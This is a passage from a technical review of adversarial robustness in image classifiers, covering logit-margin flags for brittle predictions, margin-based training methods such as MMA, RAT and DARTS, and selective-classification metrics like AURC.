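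The method can't correct for a weaker attack. If FAB leaves robust accuracy 1.3 points higher than AutoAttack does, the estimate will tend to be about 1.3 points too high, however large the sample is.

Some researchers save computation by attacking fewer images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its reported accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's, which the paper attributes to borderline images that its less compute-intensive attacks missed.

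Estimating robust accuracy at several values of ε can also help, because comparing networks at a single value can be misleading. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 robust CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. When they changed ε from its usual ℓ2 value, 17 of the networks moved by at least five places. The sampling method can use the same set of FAB distances for every value of ε, but each value needs its own λ.

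### What "free" leaves out

Once the cutoff is set, the flag needs only a subtraction and a comparison for each prediction. The preparation is not free.

The flag's biggest drawback is that it requires adversarial training. With the seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used, each training step takes about eight forward and backward passes instead of one, and the resulting network is usually less accurate on clean images. The flag adds neither problem for someone who already has a robust network, but someone with an ordinary network would have to replace it, because almost all of its decisions are brittle at the usual ε.

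The attacks on the sample take much less computation. At the speeds that Croce and Hein measured, FAB takes 10 to 100 minutes to attack 500 images and 3 to 33 hours to attack all 10,000 test images. More thorough attacks need more computation. Counting forward and backward passes separately, the combinations of attacks from Scionis and colleagues use 4,000 to 12,000 passes per image, and AutoAttack uses up to 7,566 in ℓ2. At 4,000 passes per image, preparing the flag with 500 images takes two million passes, or two per prediction if the network later makes a million predictions.

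This preparation may have to be repeated, because retraining the network can change the scale of its logits, and a new source of inputs can change how the logit margin relates to the distance. Ngnawé and colleagues measured margin consistency only on test images from the same source as the training data.

Errors in the attack that labelled the sample also affect the flag's results. Some images that FAB places beyond 8/255 may actually be closer. Suppose that 130 of the 6,000 apparently robust inputs in the earlier example are really brittle, in line with the 1.3-point difference from AutoAttack. If all 130 have large logit margins, the flag misses 330 brittle inputs instead of 200, and its catch rate falls from 95% to 92%. If they all have small logit margins, 130 of the 780 apparent false alarms were correct. Errors of this size would not change the overall result.

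Two papers give reason to doubt that FAB always finds nearly the smallest change. *AttackBench* (2024) compared 102 attack implementations by how close they came to the smallest change that any of them found. FAB was not among the five best ℓ∞ attacks on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The limit of 2,000 passes per attack may have put FAB at a disadvantage, because its implementations use two backward passes per step where other attacks use one. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left FAB out of its evaluation because FAB was much less effective against the paper's networks than the other attacks.

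The agreement with AutoAttack is reassuring for the ℓ∞ results. Scionis and colleagues scored AutoAttack against the smallest changes found by a large collection of attacks, where 100% means that AutoAttack did equally well at every ε. It scored between 98.3% and 99.9% on 30 robust networks in ℓ∞, but as low as 93.7% in ℓ2. Ngnawé and colleagues report the AutoAttack comparison only for their ℓ∞ networks on CIFAR, so the distances in their ℓ2 and ImageNet tests are less certain.

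AutoAttack can also be wrong about a particular network. It gives the second-ranked CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench a robust accuracy of 75.28%, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. For another network on the list, adding attacks borrowed from a related network cut the figure from 71.28% to 64.20%, so AutoAttack had missed small changes that could reverse the decision on about 7% of test images. A cutoff based on such labels would be too low, and the user wouldn't know. Only formal verification could rule out such errors, and it is still impractical for networks of this size.

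### Later work and stronger networks

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the main experiment. The 2026 study of lung cancer slides did not compare the logit margin with the input margin.

Kalita and Singh measured how far mild changes to an image moved its logits in 84 trained networks. In the 48 convolutional networks, this movement had almost no correlation with the logit margin, so the predictions that flipped were mostly those with small margins. This supports using the logit margin to find predictions that mild random changes could flip, but it is only weak evidence about attacks.

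Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, used a score that takes into account how fast an attack can close the gap. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they calculated

s(x) = m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁

where m(x) is the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit, and ‖∇m(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in its gradient. The second term estimates how much an ℓ∞ change of size ε can reduce the gap. A negative score means that, according to this straight-line estimate, such a change can reverse the decision.

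They chose the images with the lowest scores, relabelled each as its runner-up class, and trained a new network on the altered data. They then attacked the relabelled images that the network had learned to assign to the new class. With adversarial training and 1% of the images relabelled, changes of up to 8/255 restored the original class for 91.1% of the attacked images, while attacks of the same size succeeded on 36.8% of ordinary, correctly classified images. The relabelling probably put a new boundary close to the selected images, so this result does not show how well the score identifies brittle decisions.

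Still, the score could be useful as a flag. It needs no label if the predicted class replaces the true one, and it takes only one backward pass per input. It also has a natural cutoff at zero, so a user could try it without attacking a sample first. Its accuracy would depend on how close to linearly the gap declines.

The eight most robust networks in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, with robust accuracies from 68.06% to 73.71%, remain untested. The two most robust CIFAR-10 networks in Ngnawé and colleagues' study rank ninth and tenth, at 67.73% and 67.31%. The top eight are not new, since the ranking's 98 robust networks date from 2018 to 2024, according to Bunzel.

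The flag may well work on some of these. The fifth-ranked network uses the same training method as the tenth, where FPR@95 was 17.6%, but it is larger and was trained with 50 million synthetic images instead of 20 million. Others differ more from the tested networks. Two combine the outputs of several networks, which could change how the logit margin relates to the distance. A high rank also doesn't guarantee that the flag will work, since XU80 is eighteenth.

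Users can check the flag on one of these networks with the same attacked sample that sets the cutoff. The sample contains both margins for every image, so they can also use it to estimate τ and the false alarm rate. Ngnawé and colleagues found that their estimates of τ changed little with sample size, so a few hundred attacks should be enough to reveal a failure as clear as XU80's or DI0's.

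## Models whose logit margin misleads, and a learned substitute

On XU80 and DI0, the two CIFAR-10 networks on which the logit-margin flag fails, a flag is weak evidence that an input is brittle. If 4,000 of 10,000 inputs are brittle and the cutoff flags 95% of them, only 43% of the flagged inputs are brittle, compared with 40% of the whole set.

With non-robust inputs as the positive cases, DI0's logit margin has an AUROC of 0.67, so it contains little information about brittleness. XU80's has an AUROC of 0.83, and most of its brittle inputs have smaller logit margins than most of its robust ones. But a few brittle inputs have very large margins, and a cutoff high enough to catch them flags nearly every input. A user willing to miss more than 5% of the brittle inputs might still get some use out of XU80's logit margin, but Ngnawé and colleagues don't give false alarm rates for lower catch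 rates.

### Training that enlarges input margins directly

XU80 and DI0 are the only two of the 32 CIFAR networks whose training directly enlarged input margins. XU80 comes from *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), and DI0 comes from *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018). Ngnawé and colleagues credit DI0 to Wu and colleagues in their main results table but to Ding in their text. The text must be right, because DI0's architecture and clean accuracy of 84.36% match those of Ding's network MMA-32.

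Standard adversarial training attacks every image with the same ε. Ding and colleagues show that if an image's input margin is smaller than ε, reducing the loss at distance ε does not necessarily enlarge the margin. Xu and colleagues observed this during training, when a single step moved the boundary closer to about 29% of the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255.

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training therefore gives each image its own attack size. For a correctly classified image with input margin D(x), the aim is to minimise:

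max(0, d_max − D(x))

This rewards a larger margin until it reaches d_max, which was 32/255 for DI0. Ding and colleagues prove that reducing the loss at the nearest boundary point enlarges the margin, provided that the training step has a suitable size. In practice, each step works as follows:

1. Attack the image with PGD, then search along the resulting direction for the point where the class changes.
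2. If that point is closer than d_max, compute the cross-entropy loss there.
3. Combine this loss with the loss on the clean image, in the ratio two to one, and update the weights.

Misclassified images contribute only their ordinary loss.

Xu and colleagues add a cost to the ordinary loss for each correctly classified image whose margin R is below a limit r₀:

h(R) = exp(−αR) / α

The exponential is meant to enlarge the smallest margins first. The main CIFAR-10 experiments used α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, so the push on an image at the boundary was only about 21% stronger than on one at the limit r₀. The method finds the nearest boundary point with a modified version of FAB.

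### How this training could cause the failure

Neither method applies the loss beyond the boundary, which could remove a penalty that standard adversarial training imposes. Suppose that an image lies 2/255 from the boundary with a single rival class, and that the logit gap falls in a straight line. Training could give this image a logit margin of 1 or of 4:

| | Logit margin 1 | Logit margin 4 |
|---|---|---|
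| Gap at distance 8/255 | −3 | −12 |
| Loss at distance 8/255 | 3.05 | 12.00 |
| Loss at the boundary | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Loss on the clean image | 0.31 | 0.02 |

Standard adversarial training at 8/255 strongly favours the smaller logit margin, because a steep gap between the logits leads to a confidently wrong answer after the attack. At the boundary the two classes are tied, so the loss there is the same for either margin, and the loss on the clean image then favours the larger one. Training at the boundary could therefore leave some images with a large logit margin even though the boundary is close, and these are the images the flag misses. This would fit the pattern in XU80.

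The explanation is untested, but some alternatives look less likely. The loss on clean images can't be the whole cause, because TRADES, the method used to train TR0 and ZH0, also has a term for clean accuracy, and the flag works on both networks. XU80's architecture and data are also unlikely causes. Xu and colleagues trained XU80 with extra images from the generative models of Wang and colleagues, and the flag works well on Wang and colleagues' own network, WA80, which has the same architecture.

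Ding and colleagues' measurements show that DI0's distances are spread at least as widely as those of a network with standard adversarial training at 8/255, so margin training did not make them all similar and therefore hard to rank. DI0 classifies 64.8% of test images correctly under attacks of up to 4/255, 47.2% at 8/255, 18.9% at 16/255 and 4.8% at 24/255. The figures for the other network are 67.7%, 46.5%, 12.3% and 1.6%.

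### A margin-trained network on which the flag works

The flag can stay usable after direct margin training, as it does on DI02, one of the ten ℓ2 networks in Ngnawé and colleagues' study. DI02 is also Ding and colleagues' work. Its clean accuracy of 88.02% identifies it as their MMA-1.0, trained with a d_max of 1.0 in ℓ2. It has a τ of 0.66, an AUROC of 0.96 and an FPR@95 of 21.9% at ε = 0.5. Its τ is the lowest of the ten and its FPR@95 is the highest.

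DI0 and DI02 have the same architecture and the same form of loss, so the loss alone does not explain why DI0 does so much worse. Their limits d_max differ: DI0's is four times the test ε, while DI02's is twice. But if XU80 had the usual r₀ of 16/255, its limit was also twice the test ε, and the flag still failed. DI0 and DI02 also use different distance measures. In ℓ∞, an attack can change every pixel by the maximum amount, and the gap may close at more uneven rates.

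Ding and colleagues trained networks with three values of d_max for each distance measure, and also trained versions without the extra loss on clean images. Measuring τ on all of them would help separate these causes.

### Whether the measured distances are wrong

FAB may have overestimated many of DI0's distances, in which case the logit margin would look worse than it is. Ding and colleagues found that with the boundary loss alone, the loss changed so little around each image that PGD had trouble finding the boundary. They added the loss on clean images, which only partly corrected this. Direct PGD attacks on DI0 left a robust accuracy of 50.2% at 8/255. Adding attacks made on other networks cut it to 47.2%, and AutoAttack later cut it to 41.4%. For DI02, all three figures are between 66.1% and 66.2%. Gradient-based attacks therefore seem less reliable on DI0 than on DI02.

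Still, measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole failure. Suppose the logit margin's true AUROC on DI0 were 0.95, and FAB had wrongly placed a random selection of brittle images beyond 8/255. About 60% of the correct predictions that seemed robust would have to be brittle to bring the AUROC down to 0.67. FAB's estimates of robust accuracy differed from AutoAttack's by an average of 1.3 points across the 19 networks, so DI0's difference can be at most 25 points. Even a 25-point difference would mean that only about 37% of those predictions were brittle. Measurement error could explain the whole failure only if AutoAttack had missed many of the same small changes, or if FAB's errors were concentrated on images with small logit margins.

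### Differences between classes

Ngnawé and colleagues also compared the ten CIFAR-10 classes within one strongly consistent network and one weakly consistent one. Robust networks are often more robust on some classes than on others. In the strongly consistent network, the logit margins differed between classes in the same way as the input margins, and τ was high within every class. In the weakly consistent network, τ varied greatly from class to class.

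An overall τ or false alarm rate can therefore hide classes on which the flag is much worse than average. Setting a separate cutoff for each predicted class would help if the classes differed only in the scale of their logit margins, for instance if a margin of 2 for cats meant the same distance as a margin of 4 for ships. It would not help with a class whose own images are in the wrong order when sorted by logit margin.

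Checking each class takes more attacks, because a random sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images has only about 50 per class. With 50 images, the standard error of the τ estimate is roughly 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish a τ of 0.2 from one of 0.7, but not 0.6 from 0.7.

### The pseudo-margin

For XU80 and DI0, Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the logit margin with a pseudo-margin, a score that a small additional network learns to compute from the classifier's features h(x). They measured the input margins of 5,000 random training images, used 4,000 to train the small network and kept 1,000 for validation. The network has five fully connected layers of 512 units and a sigmoid output. Training minimises the squared difference between its output and the measured input margin, and leaves the classifier unchanged.

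The table shows the results, again with non-robust inputs as the positive cases. The last three columns assume that 4,000 of 10,000 inputs are brittle and that the cutoff catches 95% of those 4,000.

| Network and score | τ | AUROC | FPR@95 | Inputs flagged | Brittle share of flagged | Brittle share of unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI0, logit margin | 0.28 | 0.675 | 82.6% | 8,754 | 43% | 16% |
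| DI0, pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.885 | 51.1% | 6,868 | 55% | 6.4% |
| XU80, logit margin | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83.4% | 8,805 | 43% | 17% |
| XU80, pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.937 | 33.0% | 5,780 | 66% | 4.7% |

On XU80, the pseudo-margin can be used to decide which inputs to attack or verify. Its false alarm rate is about the same as the logit margin's on the worst of the other 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and attacking only the flagged inputs would avoid 42% of the attacks. On DI0, it still flags half of the robust inputs, and attacking only the flagged inputs would avoid just 31%. For either network, a flag is weak evidence that a particular decision is brittle.

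The pseudo-margin adds only about a million multiplications per image, very little next to the classifier's forward pass. Preparing it takes more computation. At the speeds Croce and Hein measured for FAB, attacking 5,000 images takes between 1.7 and 17 hours, ten times as long as attacking the 500 images used to set a logit-margin cutoff. Retraining the classifier changes its features, so the small network would need retraining too.

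Because the pseudo-margin's only input is h(x), the features of both networks must contain information about the measured distances that the logit margin does not use. The exact feature margin recovers almost none of this information and leaves FPR@95 above 80% in both networks, so the information must be in other directions of feature space or in nonlinear combinations of features.

A τ of 0.57 or 0.62 does not show that the features keep all of the information. They may have lost some of it, or 4,000 examples may have been too few for the small network to learn it. The training objective may also be a poor fit, since it rewards accurate distances, while flagging brittle predictions requires only the right order. And because the small network was trained on FAB's distances, it may also reproduce FAB's mistakes. Ngnawé and colleagues report results for the pseudo-margin only on these two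 networks, so it is unclear whether it would improve on the logit margin for models where the logit margin already works.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse can occur when training continues long after a network classifies all of its training images correctly. Each class's features gather around their average, the class averages become equally far apart, and the final layer's weight vectors line up with them.

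Complete collapse would make the logit margin useless for finding brittle decisions. Two images of the same class, one 2/255 from the boundary and the other 20/255 from it, would have identical features, so neither the logit margin nor any pseudo-margin could distinguish them.

Partial collapse need not do any harm. Write the features of an image in class i as h(x) = μ + s·v(x), where μ is the class average, v(x) is the image's deviation from it, and s shrinks as the collapse proceeds. The logit gap with a rival class j is then:

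(wᵢ − wⱼ) · μ + bᵢ − bⱼ + s (wᵢ − wⱼ) · v(x)

Only the last term differs between images of the class. Shrinking s from 1 to 0.01 makes the differences a hundred times smaller but leaves their order unchanged. The ranking gets worse only if the collapse also changes the deviations so that they no longer track the distance to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that real networks do not collapse completely, and that the remaining deviations contain the information about distance.

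They raise neural collapse as a possible threat to margin consistency but do not test it. Neural collapse does not seem to be the main problem in XU80 and DI0, whose features still contain useful information about distance. Ding and colleagues also chose the version of each network with the largest average margin on validation images, rather than the last one. Researchers could test the effect directly by saving copies of one network throughout a long training run and measuring τ and the spread of features within each class for each copy.

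### Training for margin consistency on lung-cancer slides

Sabouri Rad and colleagues tried to build margin consistency into training, with neural collapse as one of their concerns. Their networks sort 143 microscope slides of lung cancer into five growth patterns. Each slide is far too large to process whole, so they cut the collection into 203,226 patches and combined the features of each slide's patches in a weighted average. The training differs from ordinary training in three ways:

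- Slides with small logit margins count more.
- A contrastive loss draws slides of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart.
- A further loss, which they call Perturbation Fidelity, compares original features with slightly altered ones. It is meant to preserve fine differences between tissue patterns.

The losses may work against their stated aim of countering neural collapse. Sabouri Rad and colleagues report that the contrastive loss made the clusters too compact and erased structure within the classes. They intended Perturbation Fidelity to repair this, but by their formula it is lowest when all the features of a class point in the same direction, which also favours collapse. Their plots show some structure returning within the classes, but the researchers did not measure collapse directly.

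They define the input margin but report no measurements of it and no attacks on the slides. They report τ only between feature margins and logit margins, so it remains unknown whether this training made the networks margin-consistent.

The training improved accuracy, raising the best network's from 91.7% to 95.9% on the original collection. On slides from another source, accuracy was only 73% to 80%, depending on the network. These figures don't measure resistance to small changes.

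Measuring the input margins looks feasible. Extracting features takes 4.2 seconds per slide, so a hundred rounds of FAB would take at least half an hour per slide, or about three days for all 143.

### Networks without adversarial training

The slide networks may have few robust decisions to find, because their training altered features rather than images and may have left them as brittle as ordinary networks. Ding and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and found that reversing a decision took an average ℓ2 change of 0.09, far below the usual limit of 0.5. Only a quarter of the images needed more than 0.13.

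Lowering ε to 0.08, the median distance, would make half of this network's decisions count as robust. Ngnawé and colleagues did not measure τ in ordinary networks, so it is unclear how well the logit margin would rank these distances. The example with logit margins of 1 and 4 gives some reason for doubt, because ordinary training uses only the loss on clean images, which rewards a large logit margin no matter how close the boundary is. Even a perfect ranking would give little protection against attack, since an invisible change could still reverse the decisions counted as robust.

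## Whether small margins pick out wrong predictions

At the usual ε, almost every decision of an ordinary network is brittle, but some inputs still lie several times closer to the boundary than others. If misclassified inputs tend to be the closest, the margin can help find errors even in networks where it can't single out brittle decisions.

### Why errors might lie near the boundary

The egg-grading machine shows one reason to expect wrong predictions to have small margins. Its boundary is at 61 grams, and the only hens' eggs it grades wrongly weigh between 61 and 63 grams, within 2 grams of the boundary. A slightly misplaced boundary causes errors near it. But these errors are all on one side, so eggs just under 61 grams have small margins even though they are graded correctly.

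Another reason is that classes overlap, so an input near the boundary could plausibly belong to either class. In a two-class network with logit margin G, the softmax probability of the predicted class is 1/(1 + e^(−G)). If that probability is accurate, the chance of an error is 50% at a logit margin of 0, 12% at 2 and 1.8% at 4.

Neither reason explains every error, because a network can also be badly wrong about inputs far from its decision boundary. *What Does It Take to Build a* (2025) attributes much of the gap between real confidence scores and a perfect ranking to noisy data and limited model capacity. It also finds a separate loss when the data shift.

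### Selective classification and AURC

In selective classification, a classifier answers only if its confidence score reaches a threshold, and a person or another system handles the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should lower selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, and AURC is the area under it.

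Suppose a classifier makes five predictions. From most to least confident, they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

| Predictions accepted | Error rate with this ranking | Error rate with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% |

The AURC is the average of the error rates in a column, which is 19.7% for this ranking and 13% for the perfect one. A random ranking would average 40%. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because full coverage includes the wrong predictions. A network can therefore lower its AURC by ranking its errors better or by making fewer of them. AUROC, with wrong predictions as the positive cases, measures only the ranking. Here it is 0.83, because five of the six pairs of a right and a wrong prediction are in the correct order.

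Confident errors also raise AURC heavily. An error at the top of the ranking raises the error rate at every coverage level, while one at the bottom raises it only at full coverage.

The usual confidence score is the highest softmax probability. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) cite a 1970 result that no other score can pick out wrong predictions better if the softmax probabilities are the true class probabilities. A margin can therefore improve on this score only when the softmax probabilities are inaccurate.

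In some networks, confidence scores are bad at picking out wrong predictions. Cattelan and Silva studied 84 ImageNet classifiers. One of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not get its error rate on accepted images below 5%, however many it rejected. When it was already accepting few images, rejecting more raised the error rate. Cattelan and Silva fixed this without retraining. They subtracted the mean of each image's logits from those logits, divided the results by a measure of their overall size, and used the largest as the confidence score. The network could then accept 55.3% of images with a 2% error rate.

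### Input margins of right and wrong predictions

Yan and Weng tested whether the input margin itself separates right from wrong predictions. They estimated it for every test image on three versions of a ResNet-18. The table shows the median ℓ∞ distances, in units of 0.0001 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, and the AUROC for detecting wrong predictions.

| Training | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | AUROC |
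|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.825 |
| Reversed adversarial | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.825 |

In the ordinary network, the median correct prediction lies about five times as far from the boundary as the median wrong one. Both distances are tiny (0.23 and 0.04 of a brightness level), but ranking predictions by distance still helps identify the wrong ones.

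Adversarial training made the median distance 3.7 times larger for correct predictions and 2.9 times larger for wrong ones, but the AUROC hardly changed. Multiplying every distance by the same factor doesn't change their ranking, so a network can become more robust without its distances becoming any more useful for identifying wrong predictions. The adversarial training was very mild, with an ε of 0.001, about a thirtieth of the usual 8/255.

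The reversed version trains on images altered to reduce the loss rather than raise it. It moved the boundary closer to both correct and incorrect predictions, and again barely changed the AUROC.

### Training right and wrong examples in opposite directions

To widen the gap between the two groups, Yan and Weng combined both kinds of training in a method they call Radius Aware Training (RAT). For a training image x with true label y, RAT adds one of two terms to the ordinary loss:

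- if the prediction is right: the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)
- if the prediction is wrong: the minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The first term is standard adversarial training. The second looks for a small change to the image that lowers the loss. If that change is enough to correct the prediction, the loss at the changed image is already fairly low, so training adjusts the network less. If the image lies deeper inside the wrong region, training pulls the boundary towards it. Wrong predictions should therefore end up close to the boundary, where a margin score can be used to detect them. RAT approximates both terms with a single gradient step and needs labels only during training.

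The next table gives the AURC as a percentage for five networks. The input margins come from RR-BS, which searches for the boundary along one direction.

| Images and network | Ordinary training, softmax | RAT, softmax | RAT, input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 5.04 | 4.11 | 3.91 |
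| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 7.67 | 6.92 | 6.77 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 6.97 | 6.50 | 7.19 |

RAT improved the softmax score in all five networks. Replacing softmax with the input margin brought a large further gain in only one of them. On ImageNet, this replacement made the AURC worse than softmax with ordinary training, possibly because RR-BS follows a direction that mixes the routes to all 999 other classes.

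In a second experiment, on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28 with the input margin as the score, plain adversarial training raised the AUROC from 0.926 to 0.955, reversed training raised it to 0.950, and RAT raised it to 0.959. RAT's lead over plain adversarial training is smaller than the variation between runs. This contradicts the ResNet-18 result, where neither simpler method helped, and suggests that most of the gain does not depend on treating correctly and incorrectly classified examples differently. A network that has learned its training set well makes few mistakes on it, so RAT may often amount to mild adversarial training.

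RAT's training also includes Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Mixup alone lowered the WideResNet-28's softmax AURC from 0.44% to 0.31%, so it may account for part of the improvement.

When Yan and Weng kept only confident predictions, those above a given softmax probability, every score became worse at finding the remaining errors, but the input margin declined the least. With RAT, the input margin also beat the other scores on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, although the researchers had tuned all the scores on clean images.

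### What happens when the logits are rescaled

The input margin takes extra computation, so a score based only on the logits would be more convenient. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) compared the logit margin with softmax scores. They trace the idea of rejecting inputs with a small logit margin to a handwriting recogniser from 1989.

Their objection to softmax concerns the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a positive number λ leaves every prediction unchanged. The highest softmax probability becomes:

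1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−λgⱼ) over the other classes j)

Here gⱼ is the gap between the highest logit and the logit of class j. All the gaps matter when λ is small, but the smallest gap, which is the logit margin, dominates when λ is large.

Suppose input A has gaps of 1, 10 and 10 to the other three classes, and input B has three gaps of 1.2. At λ = 1, the softmax probabilities are 0.73 for A and 0.53 for B, so the classifier would reject B first. At λ = 10, the probabilities are 0.99995 for A and 0.99998 for B, so it would reject A first. The logit margins are λ for A and 1.2λ for B, so A always has the smaller margin.

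Liang and colleagues prove that as the logit scale λ grows, the rankings from three common softmax scores all approach the logit margin's. They call it "disturbing" that a researcher could make a softmax score look better or worse just by rescaling the logits. But a user can also benefit from this by choosing the scale on held-out data, a procedure called temperature scaling. Because a large scale nearly reproduces the logit margin's ranking, a well-chosen scale should let a softmax score pick out wrong predictions nearly as well as the margin does, or better.

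### Four classes at three noise levels

Liang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four classes of points in a plane. Each class has its centre in a different quadrant, at distance 1 from the origin, and normally distributed noise with variance 0.15 spreads the points around it. The best classifier assigns each point to the quadrant it lies in, so the decision boundaries are the two axes. The logit of each class is the dot product of the point and the class centre. The logit margin is therefore √2 times the distance to the nearest axis, which makes this classifier margin-consistent.

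Softmax ranks the points differently. The point (1.5, 0.1) is 0.1 from the nearest axis, while the point (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5 from both. Given the noise, the classifier has a 28% chance of being wrong about the first and a 2% chance of being wrong about the second. Their softmax probabilities are 0.478 and 0.449, so softmax would reject the second point first. It tends to give higher probabilities to points far from the origin, even if they lie almost on a boundary.

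The softmax probabilities are off because the logits are on the wrong scale. Multiplying the logits by 1/0.15, or about 6.7, turns the softmax probabilities into the true class probabilities, which give the best possible ranking. The logit margin comes close to this ranking but can misorder points where several classes meet. For example, the point (0.2, 0.2) is slightly further from the boundary than (0.15, 2), but it has a higher chance of error (25% rather than 20%) because it is close to two boundaries.

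The researchers then tested the same classifier with two levels of added noise. The error rates below follow from their settings.

| Added noise in each coordinate | Share of predictions that are wrong | Result for the logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | Better than the softmax scores |
| Up to 0.5 in either direction | 14% | Still better |
| Up to 2 in either direction | 54% | No advantage at high coverage |

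With moderate noise, most of the points that cross an axis land close to it, so their margins are small. With strong noise, many points land deep inside the wrong quadrant, and their margins are as large as those of correct predictions. Liang and colleagues consider the strong-noise case less of a concern because nobody would deploy a classifier that is wrong so often. But the example also shows that the logit margin works well under a distribution shift only if the shift produces errors near the boundary.

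### ImageNet and other real data

For ImageNet, Liang and colleagues used the pretrained network EVA, which classifies 88.8% of test images correctly. They added two kinds of shifted data: ImageNet images with moderately strong corruptions, and photographs of things outside the thousand classes, so every prediction on them is wrong. The table shows AURC as a percentage. The nearest-neighbour score measures how far an input's logits are from those of known examples.

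| Test images | Logit margin | Highest softmax probability | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.39 | 3.38 | 4.58 |
| Ordinary and corrupted | 4.77 | 5.93 | 6.78 |
| Ordinary and unknown classes | 11.7 | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| All three | 5.43 | 6.56 | 7.16 |

The logit margin beat softmax on every mixture, though the nearest-neighbour score did better when the only shifted images were from unknown classes. The logit margin's lead over softmax was greatest among the most confident predictions. Averaged over coverages up to 10%, the error rate on ordinary images was 0.16% with the logit margin and 3.20% with softmax.

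The 3.20% error rate is a sign of the fault that Cattelan and Silva describe. Softmax's error rate averaged only 2.36% over coverages up to 50%, so its most confident predictions were less reliable than its somewhat less confident ones. Much of the logit margin's advantage on EVA may therefore come from avoiding this fault in the network's softmax scores. The logit margin was also among the best scores on the three other pretrained ImageNet networks that Liang and colleagues tested.

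The logit margin had no clear advantage on two other tasks. On wildlife photographs from camera traps, the AURC was 10.2% for the logit margin and 10.0% for softmax, and on Amazon product reviews it was 12.5% and 12.3%. Adding photographs from new locations or reviews by new users left the two scores equally close.

The researchers also compared the logit margin and softmax with a network trained to produce its own abstention score. On CIFAR-10, the logit margin matched this learned score and beat softmax. On ImageNet, the logit margin and softmax did about equally well, and both beat the learned score. Softmax is therefore probably not always the weaker score on ImageNet, and the result depends on the network.

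### Dividing the gaps by the weight distances

The logit margin ignores differences in the distances between the classes' weight vectors, which the feature margin takes into account. DARTS, a training method from 2026, uses the feature margin both as a confidence score and as a target for training. Writing M(x) for the feature margin, it adds these penalties to the ordinary loss:

- for a right prediction: max(0, m_hi − M(x))²
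- for a wrong prediction: max(0, M(x) − m_lo)²

The first penalty pushes the margins of correct predictions up to at least m_hi, and the second pushes those of wrong predictions down to at most m_lo. For the ResNet-50 below, these limits were 0.7 and 0.05. DARTS has the same aim as RAT, but it uses distances in feature space, so it doesn't need an attack.

The designers of DARTS tested it on three ImageNet networks. All figures are percentages.

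| Network and measure | Ordinary training, softmax | Ordinary training, feature margin | DARTS, feature margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, AURC | 7.83 | 5.39 | 5.35 |
| ResNet-50, error at 80% coverage | 11.51 | 10.37 | 10.47 |
| ConvNeXt, AURC | 5.58 | 4.06 | 3.95 |
| ConvNeXt, error at 80% coverage | 7.76 | 7.47 | 7.46 |
| Vision transformer, AURC | 6.06 | 5.28 | 5.22 |
| Vision transformer, error at 80% coverage | 9.48 | 9.88 | 9.71 |

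Nearly all of the improvement in AURC came from changing the score, which requires no retraining. Training with DARTS lowered AURC by at most about another 0.1 points.

On the vision transformer, the feature margin lowered the AURC but raised the error rate at 80% coverage, so its risk-coverage curve must cross that of softmax. The feature margin seems to remove some very confident errors, which weigh heavily in the AURC, but keep more moderately confident ones. Softmax is the better choice on this network for a user who wants to reject only the least confident fifth of images.

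The ResNet-50's large gain also reflects an unusually weak softmax baseline. The lowest possible AURC depends only on accuracy, and this network's value implies that it was about 80% accurate. Yan and Weng's ordinary ResNet-50 was only 76.2% accurate, but its softmax AURC was lower, and therefore better, at 6.97% compared with 7.83%. Softmax was worse at ranking the more accurate network's errors, which left more room for another score to help.

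On smaller images the benefit varied. The feature margin lowered the AURC of one ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 1.11% to 0.65%, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 1.07%. The feature margin helped less on a CIFAR-100 network, where the AURC was 8.19% for softmax, 7.97% with temperature scaling and 7.88% for the feature margin. After that network was trained with DARTS, softmax with temperature scaling did better than the feature margin (7.31% against 7.69%).

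Results on corrupted images were mixed too. The designers compared a CIFAR-10 network trained with DARTS, using the feature margin, with an ordinary network using softmax. AURC improved for 14 of the 15 kinds of corruption, but AUROC fell for six, including frosted-glass blur, and the error rate at 80% coverage rose for five. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, AUROC improved for all 15. These comparisons change both the training and the score, so they don't show which one helped.

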